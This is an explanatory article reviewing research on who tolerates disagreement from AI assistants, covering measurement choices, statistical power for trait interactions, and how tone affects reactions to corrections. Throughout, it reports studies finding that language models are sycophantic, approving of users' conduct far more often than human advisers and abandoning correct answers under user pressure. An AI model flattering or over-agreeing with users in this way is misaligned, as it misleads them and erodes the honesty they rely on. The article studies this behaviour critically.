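# Individual and cultural differences in tolerance for AI disagreement

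## What counts as AI disagreement and how tolerance for it is measured

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend towards what researchers call sycophancy, which means agreeing with, validating or flattering a user more than the facts or a fair judgement support. The opposite is AI disagreement, or pushback, in which the assistant says that the user's claim, plan or conduct is mistaken or doubtful. Some people ask for pushback, while others rate the assistant lower or stop using it, and a young field of research tries to establish who reacts in which way. Tolerance for disagreement is measured by how a person's rating of an AI, continued use of it or uptake of its advice changes when it disagrees instead of agreeing. A smaller fall or a larger rise means greater tolerance.

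### One business plan, three replies

Suppose a woman wants to sell weekly meal boxes by subscription and sends her business plan to an AI assistant for comment. She assumes each customer will stay for two years, but in her own trial, described in an appendix, half the customers cancelled within three months.

An agreeing assistant praises the plan and bases a hiring schedule on the two-year figure. A neutral one shows the revenue at several cancellation rates without saying which is right. A challenging one tells her the figure is wrong, points to the trial, and adds that the business would run out of cash within a year at the trial's cancellation rate.

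The assistant's judgement is what it says is true, risky or wrong. Delivery is how it expresses that judgement: how directly, how warmly, in what order, with how much hedging, and whether as a statement or a question. The challenging assistant could open with the bad number or with a kind word about the trial without changing its judgement. But if it softens the message so much that she ends the conversation still believing in the two years, it has failed to convey its judgement.

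Refusal is different from disagreement. An assistant can decline to write her loan application without commenting on the figure, or dispute the figure and then write the application anyway. Annoyance at refusals is therefore poor evidence about tolerance for disagreement.

Suppose an excited user tells an assistant that her customers stay two years and infers that her business cannot fail. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) distinguish informational sycophancy (confirming the two-year figure), cognitive sycophancy (endorsing her inference) and affective sycophancy (amplifying her excitement). Only the claim about customers can be looked up. They also describe "critical prompting", in which an AI asks the user to explain or reconsider, and note that an assistant can agree and still ask such a question. Asking her how she arrived at two years counts as disagreement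 only if the question shows her that the assistant doubts the number.

Neutral replies can be hard to distinguish from implicit approval. If an assistant corrects a user's spelling without addressing an assumption in her message, it has not endorsed the assumption, but she may well think it has. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had trouble with this distinction when they classified AI replies to people asking for personal advice in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Their automatic labels matched human judgement well in separating explicit approval from explicit disapproval, but not in separating implicit approval from neutrality, so they left implicitly approving and neutral replies out of their main figures.

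To learn whether people mind an AI's judgement or its delivery, an experimenter has to vary the two separately. In a scenario experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants read that they were in the right or in the wrong, in either a machine-like style or the voice of a close friend. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, gave all their chatbots the same instructions on tone, so that only the stance towards the user's views differed. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, changed agreement and conversational style together, and they say they cannot tell which of the two their participants disliked.

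### What researchers record

Ratings are the most common outcome measure. Cheng and colleagues asked participants to rate the quality of the response on a seven-point scale and to complete a ten-item trust questionnaire, with six items on moral trust (such as whether the AI has integrity) and four on performance. Naveed and Fain asked about respect, trust and satisfaction. The choice of item matters because a user can find an assistant both capable and rude.

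*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) measures perceived sycophancy with eight items in three factors: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (excessive flattery, eagerness to please) and excitement. Obsequiousness was associated with lower trust, excitement with higher trust, and uncritical agreement with neither, so a single sycophancy score can hide opposite reactions. However, the raters were reading someone else's conversation, and watching a stranger be corrected is a milder experience than being corrected oneself.

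Having people choose between assistants shows which one they prefer, but not how strongly. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 500 people held three-turn conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, labelled only A, B and C, and then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. This is closer to what people do when they have several apps on a phone, but someone who barely prefers the sycophantic AI counts the same as someone who cannot stand the challenging one.

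Researchers usually measure intention to return as a stated preference. Cheng and colleagues, for example, asked participants how likely they were to use the model for similar questions. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, attached an incentive to the answer, giving participants a reason to say what they really wanted. This brings the measure closer to revealed preference, or what people choose when the choice has consequences.

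Measuring whether people change their minds requires recording their views before the conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants which way they were leaning on a decision, let some of them chat, and then recorded the final decision. Naveed and Fain recorded participants' opinions and confidence before and after discussions of topics such as a four-day working week. On a question like that, researchers can measure whether opinions changed, but not whether they moved towards the truth.

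Where a correct answer exists, researchers can measure accuracy or learning. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 students two faulty machine-learning programs to repair, each with four planted errors, and tested their beliefs about the task before and after. The two chatbots in the study differed only when a student held a misconception, which one endorsed and the other corrected. This makes the study an unusually clean test of warranted disagreement. Accuracy is not a form of tolerance, but it is needed to interpret uptake. A student who accepts every correction, including the wrong ones, is deferential, but a measure of uptake alone would score that student as highly tolerant.

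A statement that some group "tolerates disagreement" is incomplete unless it names the outcome, because these outcomes can differ. Bo and colleagues' students rated the two chatbots alike although they did worse with the agreeable one. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the more independent AI lower although they changed their opinions as often with it as with the others. The founder of the meal-box company might give the challenging assistant two stars, cut her retention figure that evening and use the same assistant again next month. She would be intolerant as measured by ratings but tolerant as measured by uptake and continued use. Another founder might praise the assistant's honesty, give it five stars and change nothing.

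### Compared with what?

The choice of comparison reply matters as much as the choice of outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users rate an agreeing assistant 5.6, a neutral one 5.1 and a challenging one 4.5. Relative to the neutral assistant, affirmation raises the rating by 0.5 and contradiction lowers it by 0.6. A study without the neutral assistant would show only the total difference of 1.1, with no way to separate the two effects. That same difference could come from a love of praise in one person and a hatred of being corrected in another.

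Ibrahim and colleagues designed their neutral AI to isolate the effect of affirmation. They had the model reply without instructions about what stance to take, then used a second call to remove any remaining validating language. In their live experiment, Cheng and colleagues used a much stronger contrast, instructing the non-sycophantic model to treat the user's conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A user who dislikes that kind of judgment may still welcome a factual correction, such as one to a spreadsheet.

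Default assistants are hard to use as a baseline because they already agree with users a good deal. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, the unprompted model matched the user's stated view 71.7 per cent of the time on one opinion benchmark, where 50 per cent would be neutral. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a default with a more sycophantic assistant, which tests whether people want more agreement than they already get but gives little evidence of how they would respond to less. Their finding that participants did not want extra sycophancy is therefore compatible with Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that a majority of participants chose a sycophantic AI over neutral and challenging ones. Defaults also differ between models, so the meaning of a comparison with "the default" depends on the model used.

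### Liking AI and tolerating disagreement

To study differences between people, researchers add a moderator: a trait or circumstance of the person that changes the size of the effect of disagreement. The standard model is

Y = b0 + b1·D + b2·T + b3·D·T

Y is the outcome, here a rating. D is 0 when the AI agrees and 1 when it disagrees. T is the trait, coded 0 for people low in it and 1 for people high in it. One example is need for cognition, a stable tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. The coefficient b0 is the rating low-T people give the AI when it agrees, and b1 is how much their rating changes when it disagrees. The coefficient b2 is the difference between high-T and low-T people's ratings when the AI agrees. Disagreement changes high-T people's rating by b1 + b3, so b3 is the difference in tolerance between the two groups.

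The invented ratings below, on a seven-point scale, set a comparison group beside two groups that a careless analysis could easily confuse.

| Group | AI agrees | AI disagrees | Change | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group (T = 0) | 5.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 | b0 = 5.0, b1 = −1.0 |
| Generous raters (T = 1) | 6.0 | 5.0 | −1.0 | b2 = +1.0, b3 = 0 |
| Tolerant raters (T = 1) | 5.0 | 4.8 | −0.2 | b2 = 0, b3 = +0.8 |

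Generous raters like AI more than the comparison group does, but they mind disagreement exactly as much. A researcher who showed people only the disagreeing assistant would see the generous group rate it 5.0 and the comparison group 4.8, and would wrongly conclude that the generous group was more tolerant. It is easy to make the same mistake when a survey reports that some nationality or age group rates a critical chatbot highly. The same pattern appears in Cheng and colleagues' data, where gender, AI use and agreeableness were associated with people's evaluations of the AI, but no trait significantly moderated the effect of sycophancy.

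A positive b3 also needs careful interpretation. If the scale stops at 7, a very generous rater who gives the agreeing assistant a 7 might have given it an 8, so the scale may hide part of the drop. Experimenters randomly assign D but not need for cognition. People high in need for cognition may also differ in schooling or experience with chatbots, so b3 can show who reacts differently but not why.

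### Why differences between people are hard to detect

Take N people, half of whom meet the disagreeing AI, with the trait split evenly inside each half. Let σ be the standard deviation of ratings within each of the four cells. The average effect of disagreement compares two means of N/2 people each, and its standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

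The interaction b3 is a difference between two differences. It draws on four means of only N/4 people each:

√(4 · σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The interaction, meaning the difference between two groups' effects, has twice the standard error of the average effect. If disagreement lowers ratings by 1.25 points in one group and 0.75 in the other, the average effect is 1.0 and the interaction is 0.5, so the interaction's signal-to-noise ratio is a quarter of the average effect's. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, matching the average effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many participants. If 200 are enough to detect the average effect, detecting the interaction takes 3,200.

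Gelman (2023) derives this requirement in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* and calculates the consequences of ignoring it. A study with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the average effect has a 10 per cent chance of detecting an interaction half that size. When the estimated interaction does reach statistical significance, it is on average more than three times its true size. A large moderating effect found in a small sample is therefore likely to be exaggerated, even when the moderator is real.

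The factor of sixteen assumes that the interaction is half the size of the average effect, which Gelman treats as a reasonable default. With effects of 10 and 30 in the two groups, the factor falls to four, and with 0 and 40 it falls to one. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* therefore classifies interactions by whether the moderator reverses, abolishes or shrinks an effect. A study of ordinary size could detect people who rate an AI higher for contradicting them, if they exist, but would mostly miss people who mind contradiction only a little less than others do.

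The same arithmetic shows that finding no moderators in a study like Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, which had 800 participants, rules out large differences but not moderate ones. The effect of sycophancy on rated quality was 0.46 points, and the confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.10. For an evenly split trait, the interaction would have a standard error near 0.20, so a difference would have to be about 0.56 points, larger than the average effect, to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected. One half of the sample could have reacted more than twice as strongly as the other, and the difference would quite possibly have gone undetected. Short questionnaires make moderators even harder to detect because random error in T tends to pull b3 towards zero, and the personality survey in that experiment had ten items for five traits.

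Data Colada, a blog on research methods, warns that comparing whether each group's effect is significant can produce false moderators. Suppose experts mark a disagreeing AI down by 0.5 points and novices by 0.3, each with a standard error of 0.22. Only the experts' drop is statistically significant, so a researcher might conclude that only experts mind. But the difference between the groups is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.31, which is no evidence that they differ. The test has to be on b3, which measures that difference.

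### Lasting trait or passing mood

Even a correctly measured drop may describe a bad Tuesday. The founder who bristles at the assistant today may have slept badly, or may be touchy about this plan and nothing else. Separating the person from the occasion requires several measurements of each person, and the useful quantity is the share of variance that lies between persons:

share = between-person variance / (between-person variance + within-person variance)

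In a hypothetical study, researchers record each person's drop in rating on many days. People's long-run averages have a variance of 0.2, and each person's daily drops vary around their own average with a variance of 0.6. Lasting differences between people therefore account for 0.2/0.8, or 25 per cent, of the variance in single-day drops. A perfect questionnaire about the lasting trait would then correlate at most 0.5 (the square root of 0.25) with the drop on any one day. Averaging over twelve days reduces the day-to-day variance to 0.05 and raises the share due to lasting differences to 80 per cent.

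The calculation has to use the drop in a person's rating under disagreement, not the raw rating, because raw ratings can be very stable across weeks simply because some people are generous raters (b2). Ibrahim and colleagues had participants hold twelve conversations over three weeks, and their statistical model gave each person a separate baseline. But each participant kept the same kind of AI throughout, so the data can show who rates high consistently but not how much one person's rating falls under disagreement. Bo and colleagues' students used both chatbots, but only once each, so a student's result can't separate a lasting disposition from chance variation on the day.

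Tolerance for disagreement can also depend on the topic. A man may always accept correction about his code calmly but always resent it about his marriage. In a study that changed the topic at each session, this stable pattern would look like moodiness. To tell the two apart, a study must test the same person's response to both agreement and disagreement on several topics, repeating each combination.

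## How people react on average, and how much they differ

On average, people rate an AI lower when it disagrees with them, by about half a point on a seven-point scale in the largest experiments. Reactions vary considerably, however. When researchers let 500 people choose between assistants, at least a fifth wanted to continue with the one that challenged them. Researchers have also tested many traits that might predict who minds disagreement and found almost no links, but most of their tests could only have detected very large differences.

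### How far ratings fall

Cheng and colleagues measured the fall in two settings. In the first, which was hypothetical, 804 people each read one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they have behaved badly. In one dispute, a man shares the news of his wife's pregnancy during Christmas at his brother's house, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. The top-voted commenter on each dispute thought the poster was in the wrong, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had sided with the poster. Participants imagined themselves as the poster and read an AI reply that either sided with them or judged them to be in the wrong.

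In the live study, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with either an approving or a disapproving version of GPT-4o. Those who used the approving version rated its quality 0.46 points higher, and their likelihood of using it again 0.61 points higher, than those who used the disapproving version.

These gaps are small compared with the differences between people. In the regression results, the disapproving assistant's average quality rating was about 5.3 out of 7, so people told for eight rounds that they were in the wrong still mostly thought well of the replies. The confidence interval for intention to return implies a standard deviation of about 2 points within each group, so a randomly chosen user of the approving assistant would state a higher intention to return than a randomly chosen user of the disapproving one only about 59 per cent of the time.

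Averaged over both reply styles, the preference for agreement in the hypothetical study was close to that in the live study, with differences of 0.42 for quality and 0.54 for return. The larger coefficients of 0.64 for quality and 0.83 for return apply only to replies in a machine-like style. When the reply sounded like a close friend, the advantage of agreement was about 0.22 for quality and 0.26 for return.

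That closeness is a little surprising, because only the hypothetical study's disagreement was backed by a crowd's verdict. For the live study, the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts in which reasonable people could side with either party, and the disapproving assistant disapproved regardless. Some participants who marked it down were presumably right to. The similar averages hint that people's ratings depend little on whether the disagreement is deserved, but the studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

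These figures come from the October 2025 preprint, with 1,604 participants. *Science* published an enlarged version in 2026. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports more than 2,400 participants, and The Decoder reports three experiments on people instead of two. In both versions, participants trusted the sycophantic replies more and were more likely to want to return.

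Naveed and Fain found a larger fall with a milder form of disagreement. They gave each of 200 people one of four assistants built on the same OpenAI model: an "objective" one told to put accuracy before agreement, a softly sycophantic one, a strongly sycophantic one, and the default. They also tested the assistants on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, with a simulated user repeatedly arguing for a wrong or alternative answer. The objective assistant finished with 81.9 per cent correct, against 59.6 per cent for the default and 8.7 per cent for the strongly sycophantic one. Yet participants who discussed policy questions rated the objective assistant lowest of the four on respect and satisfaction, and trusted it less than the default.

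| Experiment | More agreeable AI compared with | Outcome and scale | Advantage of the more agreeable AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Disapproving AI | Quality, 1–7 | 0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| | | Intention to return, 1–7 | 0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |
| | | Moral trust, 0–7 | 0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Naveed and Fain, policy discussion | Objective AI (against the default) | Satisfaction, 1–5 | 0.64 (0.39 to 0.90) |
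| | | Trust, 1–5 | 0.52 (0.25 to 0.78) |
| | | Respect, 1–5 | 0.78 (0.53 to 1.03) |

Satisfaction fell by 16 per cent of the available range, while quality in the live chat study fell by only 8 per cent. One would expect the reverse, since being told that you treated a friend badly is worse than hearing a counterargument about plastic bags. The instructions on tone may explain the difference. Both of Cheng and colleagues' live assistants were told to stay polite, respectful and empathic. The objective assistant was also told to be respectful, but to skip unnecessary praise and keep its answers short. The respect rating fell most, which would fit a reaction to curtness at least as well as a reaction to disagreement.

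Surprise may also affect how people react to disagreement from an AI. Cheng and colleagues put general advice questions to eleven models. Among replies that took a clear side, the models approved of the user's conduct in 77 to 94 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for human advisers. Stanford reports that, in the published version, the models approved 49 per cent more often than humans on average across the general and Reddit-based questions. Someone used to that level of approval may read ordinary candour as hostility, although none of these experiments tested whether people get used to a more critical assistant.

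### Whom people choose, and whether they stay

When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled assistants, 54.6 per cent, or 273 people, chose to continue with the sycophantic one. The remaining 227 people divided between the neutral and the challenging AI, and the published test statistic reveals how. With three options and 500 people, an even split would give each assistant 166.7 choices. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared distances of the actual counts from that number and divides by it:

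χ² = [(273 − 166.7)² + (a − 166.7)² + (b − 166.7)²] / 166.7 = 103.35, with a + b = 227

The only whole numbers that fit are 125 and 102. Swapping them gives the same result in the formula, so we cannot tell which count belongs to which assistant, but either way between 20 and 25 per cent of participants chose the challenging AI.

The people who chose the challenging AI were not necessarily all tolerant of disagreement. Participants with no preference still had to choose, and a third of them would pick the challenging AI by chance. If about 60 per cent of participants had chosen at random, that would be enough to produce 102 choices of the challenging AI. The reasons people gave suggest that at least some had a real preference. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice, while those who chose the sycophantic AI were more likely to say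 that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they cited useful advice.

A longer study by the same team assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it in twelve sessions over three weeks. The researchers chose topics on which the user was doing or considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that agreeing with the user would have a downside. People with the sycophantic AI felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. Compared with people who had the neutral AI, they also came closer to preferring the AI over friends and family for personal advice, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. But they were slightly less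 satisfied with their real social lives by the end, at 5.51 against 5.70.

Of the participants assigned to any AI, 84.3 per cent completed all twelve sessions, and the drop-out rate did not differ significantly between the three assistants, including the challenging one. Participants earned a bonus for finishing, so this is weak evidence about whether people would keep using a challenging AI when they could easily switch to a more flattering app. It does show that people can put up with regular disagreement for three weeks when they have a reason to.

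Naveed and Fain asked participants for at least four exchanges per discussion, but a fault in the interface let some people stop sooner. Participants did so to about the same extent with every assistant, averaging 3.57 exchanges with the objective one and 3.38 with the default.

The objective assistant also had effects that satisfaction scores don't measure. Participants became less confident of their opinion in 13.9 per cent of discussions with it, compared with 3.6 per cent with the default assistant. However, the overall test for differences in these drops fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. In a separate experiment, 198 people drafted emails and revised them after feedback. Those who used the objective assistant added about 15 words on average, compared with about 7 for those who used the softly sycophantic one, but the quality of the final emails did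 not differ detectably.

### Why people ask for truth and reward agreement

Naveed and Fain report that participants in Coelho and Hale's international survey for *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what kinds of support they would want in a conversation about a personal problem. Participants wanted far more validation and emotional support from someone close to them than from an AI, but about as much practical information from either. In another experiment, 391 people talked to a sycophantic or a neutral AI, and they credited the sycophantic one with more validation and emotional support but no more information. Most people choose the sycophantic AI, even though it stands out for the kinds of support they say they want more from someone close to them.

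Part of the gap may arise because people don't see agreement as a departure from truth. Stanford reports that participants called sycophantic and non-sycophantic AIs objective at the same rate, and infers that they could not tell when an AI was being overly agreeable. The preprint's evidence for this is weaker than that suggests. Cheng and colleagues searched participants' written reflections for descriptions of the AI as objective or unbiased, and found them in 7 per cent of reflections on the sycophantic AI and 8 per cent on the other, so more than nine in ten people did not raise the subject. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants did notice how much their assistant validated or challenged them. People may well see that an assistant is supportive without concluding that it is biased.

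A person can also want nothing except the truth and still trust an agreeing assistant more. Suppose a user is 80 per cent sure of her answer to a yes-or-no question. She thinks an unfamiliar assistant is equally likely to be good (right 90 per cent of the time) or useless (right half the time). A good assistant would disagree with her when she is right and it errs, or when she is wrong and it does not:

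0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

A useless assistant would disagree with her half the time, and a good one 26 per cent of the time. After a disagreement, she should put the probability that the assistant is good at 0.26/(0.26 + 0.50), or 34 per cent. After an agreement, she should put it at 0.74/(0.74 + 0.50), or 60 per cent. She is reasoning correctly, because she thinks she is probably right, and that makes a disagreement evidence that the assistant is bad at its job. If she had thought she was only 50 per cent likely to be right, she could not have learned anything about the assistant's quality from its answer.

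On this account, the survey answers and the ratings do not conflict, because people who believe they are right expect a truthful assistant to agree with them. But this cannot be the whole explanation. It predicts lower trust after disagreement but does not explain why people feel less respected, and respect fell more than trust in Naveed and Fain's experiment. It also does not explain why people pick an assistant because it understood them best. Some of the preference for agreement seems to be that people simply like being agreed with, which few would list in a survey about what they want from AI.

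### The search for people who react differently

An average effect of 0.61 points could mean that everyone leaned towards the agreeing assistant by 0.61, or that three quarters of people leaned towards it by a full point and a quarter leaned about half a point the other way. Each participant in Cheng and colleagues' experiments met only one assistant, so the researchers couldn't measure how much any one person favoured the agreeing one. They could, however, test whether the average effect changed with people's traits.

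Participants completed a short questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They also reported their age, gender, ethnicity, attitudes to AI, how many AI models they had heard of, and how many they used and how often. The researchers tested whether each of these changed the effect of sycophancy on six outcomes: quality, intention to return, two kinds of trust, how right participants thought they had been, and their willingness to repair the relationship.

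With so many tests, some will look significant by luck, so the researchers controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results they declare significant. One interaction remained significant. In the hypothetical study, an agreeing reply did more to convince people they were in the right if they had more positive attitudes to AI, by an extra 0.31 points for each point on the attitude scale. This is a difference in persuasion, so it is little evidence about tolerance. The same people showed no sign of rating the agreeing AI especially highly, and the interaction did not reappear in the live study.

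The corrected p-values imply 22 tests per outcome in the hypothetical study and 21 in the live one, or 258 in total. If no trait made any difference, about 13 of those tests would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Cheng and colleagues list 12. The interaction with attitudes to AI is hard to dismiss as chance, because its p-value was about 0.0001, but the other eleven look like chance results.

The evidence for a gender difference is fragile. In the live study, agreement raised intention to return by roughly 0.3 points for men and 0.9 for women, a difference of 0.58 points. That difference was not significant after correction, and the hypothetical study showed no such difference for the same outcome. The result for agreeableness is just as fragile. Unexpectedly, the more agreeable people were, the less an agreeing assistant raised their intention to return.

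Traits were much better predictors of how generously people rated any AI. In the live study, each extra point of positive attitude towards AI went with a 0.43-point higher intention to return, whichever assistant the person had used. Two people two points apart on the attitude scale would therefore differ on average by 0.86 points in their intention to return, which is more than the effect of the assistant's stance.

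Ibrahim and colleagues announced their moderator tests before collecting data, which guards against picking out chance results afterwards. They found no sign that the effects of sycophantic AI were concentrated among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more prior trust in AI. How often people used AI made no difference to their ratings of its support. In the experiment that asked people how they expected a later talk with a friend or relative to go, closeness to that person also made no difference.

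These null results are limited evidence about tolerance for AI disagreement. Two of the three experiments with moderator tests compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one, so they tested who likes affirmation and included no disagreement. The three-week study included a challenging AI, but three of its four primary outcomes were about the participants themselves: whether they felt understood by other people, their intellectual humility, and whether they rated themselves above others. Only the fourth, their inclination to seek advice from the AI instead of from friends and family, comes close to measuring tolerance.

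### How large a difference could have gone unseen

Cheng and colleagues conclude that anyone can be susceptible to sycophantic AI, partly because controlling for people's traits barely changed the size of the effect. But a randomised experiment should produce that result whether or not people differ in susceptibility. Random assignment gives both assistants a similar mix of people, so controlling for age or personality leaves the average effect about the same. That average can be 0.61 even if one group reacts strongly and another hardly at all. Only the interaction tests can show such differences, and their power is limited.

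In the live study, the smallest difference between groups that could be reliably detected is about as large for intention to return as for rated quality. The average effect on intention to return has a standard error of 0.14, so its interaction with an evenly split trait has a standard error of about 0.28, close to the 0.27 reported for gender. An effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected. The effect would have to differ between the two halves of the sample by nearly 0.8 points, which is again more than the main effect.

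Correcting for multiple tests makes statistical significance even harder to reach. If only one of the 21 traits truly mattered, it would need a p-value of about 0.0024 and a difference of about 1.1 points.

Suppose a trait matters so much that half the participants favour the agreeing assistant by 0.92 points and the other half by 0.31, a third as much. A single uncorrected test would detect that difference 59 per cent of the time, and the corrected procedure would detect it about 20 per cent of the time. An uncorrected test would need about 5,300 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference half as large.

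The null results make it unlikely that men, or people high in agreeableness, are indifferent to whether an AI agrees with them. If half the sample had accounted for the entire effect and the other half had not minded disagreement at all, even the corrected test would have detected the difference about nine times in ten. The test is less sensitive to differences involving smaller groups. If a trait applied to one person in five, roughly the share who chose the challenging AI, the standard error would rise to 0.35, and that group would have to differ from everyone else by almost a full point for the test to detect it.

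Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study had 1,364 participants but divided them into four groups, so the comparison between the sycophantic and the neutral AI used only about 680 of them. The reported effect size implies a standard error of about 0.15 for the 0.37-point shift towards the AI as a source of advice. For the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a trait's influence, the shift would have to differ by more than 0.8 points between people high and low in that trait, which is over twice the average shift. Even if the whole shift had come from one half of the participants, the test would have missed the difference between the halves about three times in ten.

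None of these studies can detect differences between countries. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited only in the United States, as did Naveed and Fain. Cheng and colleagues used the same recruitment website and recorded ethnicity in American categories, and about three quarters of their participants were white. Only the three-week study matched its sample to the US census on age, gender and ethnicity. Ibrahim and colleagues expect that the effects of sycophantic AI could differ in size or even direction where norms of social support are different.

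## Why wording and tone change the reaction to a correction

People who rate an assistant lower for disagreeing may object to its judgement or only to its wording or tone. Experiments that hold the judgement fixed show that wording can matter a great deal, sometimes more than whether the AI agrees. Softer wording helps much less when the assistant was already polite, and people can miss a gentle correction.

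### From reading a correction to acting on it

A correction can only bother or help someone who notices it. The founder of the meal-box company might skim a long reply and take "retention may deserve another look" for a routine remark. She would then rate the assistant as if it had agreed with her. How often people miss a correction like this probably depends on how closely they read, how well they know the subject and how used they are to indirect criticism, which is more common in some cultures than in others.

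If she does notice, she has to decide whether to take the objection seriously. That depends on how competent she thinks the assistant is, what she thinks it is trying to do, and perhaps whose side it seems to be on. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), researchers gave a chatbot a party identity and a position on an issue. They found that conversations reduced polarisation when the chatbot broke expectations, either by disagreeing with people whose party it shared or by agreeing with people from the other party.

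A person who is corrected may feel reactance, the urge to resist a message that seems to threaten one's freedom to decide. Researchers usually measure it by asking whether a message made people angry and whether it seemed to pressure or manipulate them. Strong reactance can produce a boomerang effect, in which people cling to a choice because someone told them to drop it.

Face is the public self-image that a person claims in an interaction, such as that of a competent founder, and open disagreement can damage it. Telling a founder "Your figure is wrong" threatens her face but leaves her free to do as she likes, whereas "You should hire fewer people" threatens her freedom without necessarily implying that she is incompetent. Some people worry about face even with a machine. In the experiment reported in *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), one participant felt that the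 chatbot took them for an idiot, and another did not want to disappoint it even though it was a robot.

She can then revise the plan, argue, ignore the point or leave. These steps can vary in order, since someone stung by the first sentence may decide only afterwards that the assistant is incompetent. Two founders who both give the assistant two stars may have different reasons. A kinder tone might help a lot if a founder accepts the point but resents how it was made, but it will not help much if she thinks the assistant knows nothing about subscriptions.

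### Blunt, polite and deliberately clumsy

Cox and colleagues asked 158 people in the United States to imagine having plans that went against a recommendation, such as eating fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. Each person told a chatbot about one plan that mainly affected themselves and one that affected society, such as flying to visit a relative. The chatbot then corrected them in one of three styles.

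The direct chatbot told people what they should not do and what they should do instead. The polite one suggested an alternative without insisting on it. The third used "verbal leakage", in which a chatbot seems to let its real opinion slip and then corrects itself, as in "a, um, less necessary—I mean—a large TV".

| Outcome | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger (1–7) | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
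| Threat to freedom (1–7) | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise (1–7) | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness (1–7) | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Answers reporting no effect on the plan | 52% | 27% | 40% |
| Answers reporting a change of plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |

People who met the polite chatbot said they would change their plan three times as often as those who met the direct one. Each participant gave two answers, but the significance test treated all 316 answers as independent, which exaggerates the evidence. The result would remain significant at the 5% level even if each person's two answers had always matched. In that case, the effective sample would be half as large and the chi-squared statistic would fall from 20.7 to 10.3, giving a p-value of about 0.035.

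One participant showed clear reactance, wanting to watch television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct". The direct style was less persuasive on societal matters than on personal ones (2.39 against 2.84), and one participant objected that the chatbot had no business pushing them to vote.

The polite chatbot also had drawbacks. Some participants found it bland or forgettable, several found it condescending, and others wished it had been firmer. Verbal leakage divided people even more. Some enjoyed being called out by what felt like a sarcastic friend, while others found the chatbot rude or doubted its competence. Cox and colleagues connect these differences to whether people see a chatbot as a companion or a tool.

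The chatbots differed in more than tone. The researchers told the direct chatbot that it did not need to give reasons, while the other two could give them, so participants may have disliked the missing explanation as much as the bluntness. Even so, average anger stayed well below the midpoint of the scale for every style.

### Blunt arguments can still persuade

A blunt chatbot that gives reasons can change minds as well as a gentle one. The evidence comes from research on conversational receptiveness, which means using language that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view, even if the speaker completely disagrees with it. Receptive speakers typically hedge, point out areas of agreement, acknowledge the other person's perspective and phrase things positively.

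*Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,035 US adults. Participants gave their views on Ukraine, the federal budget, guns and energy, and then discussed with an AI the issue on which they were most extreme. They knew it was an AI and had to send it at least six messages.

In the first experiment, one chatbot argued against participants bluntly, another did so receptively, and a third was receptive and also practised active listening by asking questions about their views. A control group chatted about firefighters. The second experiment dropped the chatbot that was only receptive.

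Compared with the control group, the blunt chatbot made people's opinions less extreme by 0.28 standard deviations and the listening chatbot by 0.27. The confidence interval for the difference between the two chatbots runs from about −0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, so any difference is probably small. People's prior attitudes to AI did not detectably change how far their opinions moved, and neither did their intellectual humility, meaning their readiness to admit the limits of what they know.

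Delivery strongly affected how people felt. On a thermometer scale, users of the listening chatbot felt 0.55 standard deviations warmer towards people who disagreed with them than users of the blunt one did. In the first experiment, receptive language without the questions produced a gap of the same size. Users of the listening chatbot were also 1.35 standard deviations more willing to talk to it again than users of the blunt one were. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a random user of the listening chatbot would be more willing to return than a random user of the blunt one about 83 per cent of the time.

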